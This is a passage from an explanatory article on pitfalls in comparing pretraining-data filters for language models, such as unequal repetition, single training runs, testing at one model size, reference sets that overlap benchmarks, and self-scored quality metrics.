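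In the invented corpus, the ranking reverses. The curated test text is half encyclopaedia articles and half code. The table gives the divergence of each test text from three selections of 400 documents, where lower is better.

| Selection | Test on a random sample of the pool | Test on curated text |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1.61 |
| Inverse density | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Highest ratings | Infinite | 0.69 |

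The highest-rated selection has an infinite divergence on the first test because it contains no shop pages. These figures show only the direction of the effect. In a real model, most of the effect comes from predicting a kind of text better after training on more of it.

Multiple-choice benchmarks test a very narrow, curated range of material. Their questions cover school science, academic subjects and everyday situations, so a model can predict song lyrics or product descriptions badly without scoring lower. Many quality classifiers learn from questions, answers and explanations, which resemble the tests.

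Both kinds of test favor some kinds of text over others. A random web sample weights each kind, including boilerplate, by its share of the web, and a benchmark gives most kinds no weight. Instead of averaging the loss, developers can report it separately for news, forums, code, fiction and each language, so that any decision about how much each one matters is explicit.

### Mistakes that make a comparison misleading

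When selections differ in size, a fixed training budget means that the smaller ones are repeated more often. Turki and colleagues showed their models each token at most twice, except in Arabic, where they had too little text and repeated the strictest selection ten times and the next strictest five times. A weak result for a strict Arabic filter could therefore come from the repetition rather than the filter. Comparing the filter's selection with a random one of the same size, repeated the same number of times, would separate the two effects.

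Single training runs are another problem. Negoiță and colleagues say they had the resources for only one run per dataset. If scores from the same set-up vary between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two datasets' scores has a standard error of 0.7 points with one run each and 0.4 with three.

The code results of Ma and colleagues suggest how large this variation can be. Web text from leverage sampling at 40% did better on code than the 50% selection in two of the three mixtures, by 0.002 and 0.003 bits per byte, and worse in the third, by 0.009. That swing is nearly as large as the 0.012 gap between the quality filter and leverage sampling in the table. The filter's disadvantage on code is credible mainly because it appeared against the 40% leverage selection in every mixture, and less because of its size in any one of them.

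Testing at one model size can also mislead. Fan and colleagues trained two models on UltraFineWeb, a version of FineWeb filtered with a fastText classifier. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.9 points higher than the same model trained on plain FineWeb, but a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model scored 1.2 points lower than its plain FineWeb counterpart. The cause is unclear because the two models also differed in design and training length. Still, a developer who had tested only the smaller model would have adopted a filter that lowered the larger one's score.

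The reference set may resemble the benchmark, or even include it. Turki and colleagues trained their classifiers to recognize good text partly on a multilingual version of MMLU and on Include, a collection of exam questions from many countries. Three of their seven Spanish tests are versions of the same two benchmarks. Compared with no filtering, the multilingual classifier raised scores by an average of 2.6 points on those three tests and 1.9 on the other four. Most of the benefit therefore isn't specific to the shared benchmarks, but 1.9 points is the fairer estimate.

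The model used to select documents should not be used to evaluate the selection either. The CuraWeb paper reports a higher average quality score for its final dataset than for DCLM, 0.52 against 0.45, but the scores come from the same model used to choose the documents.
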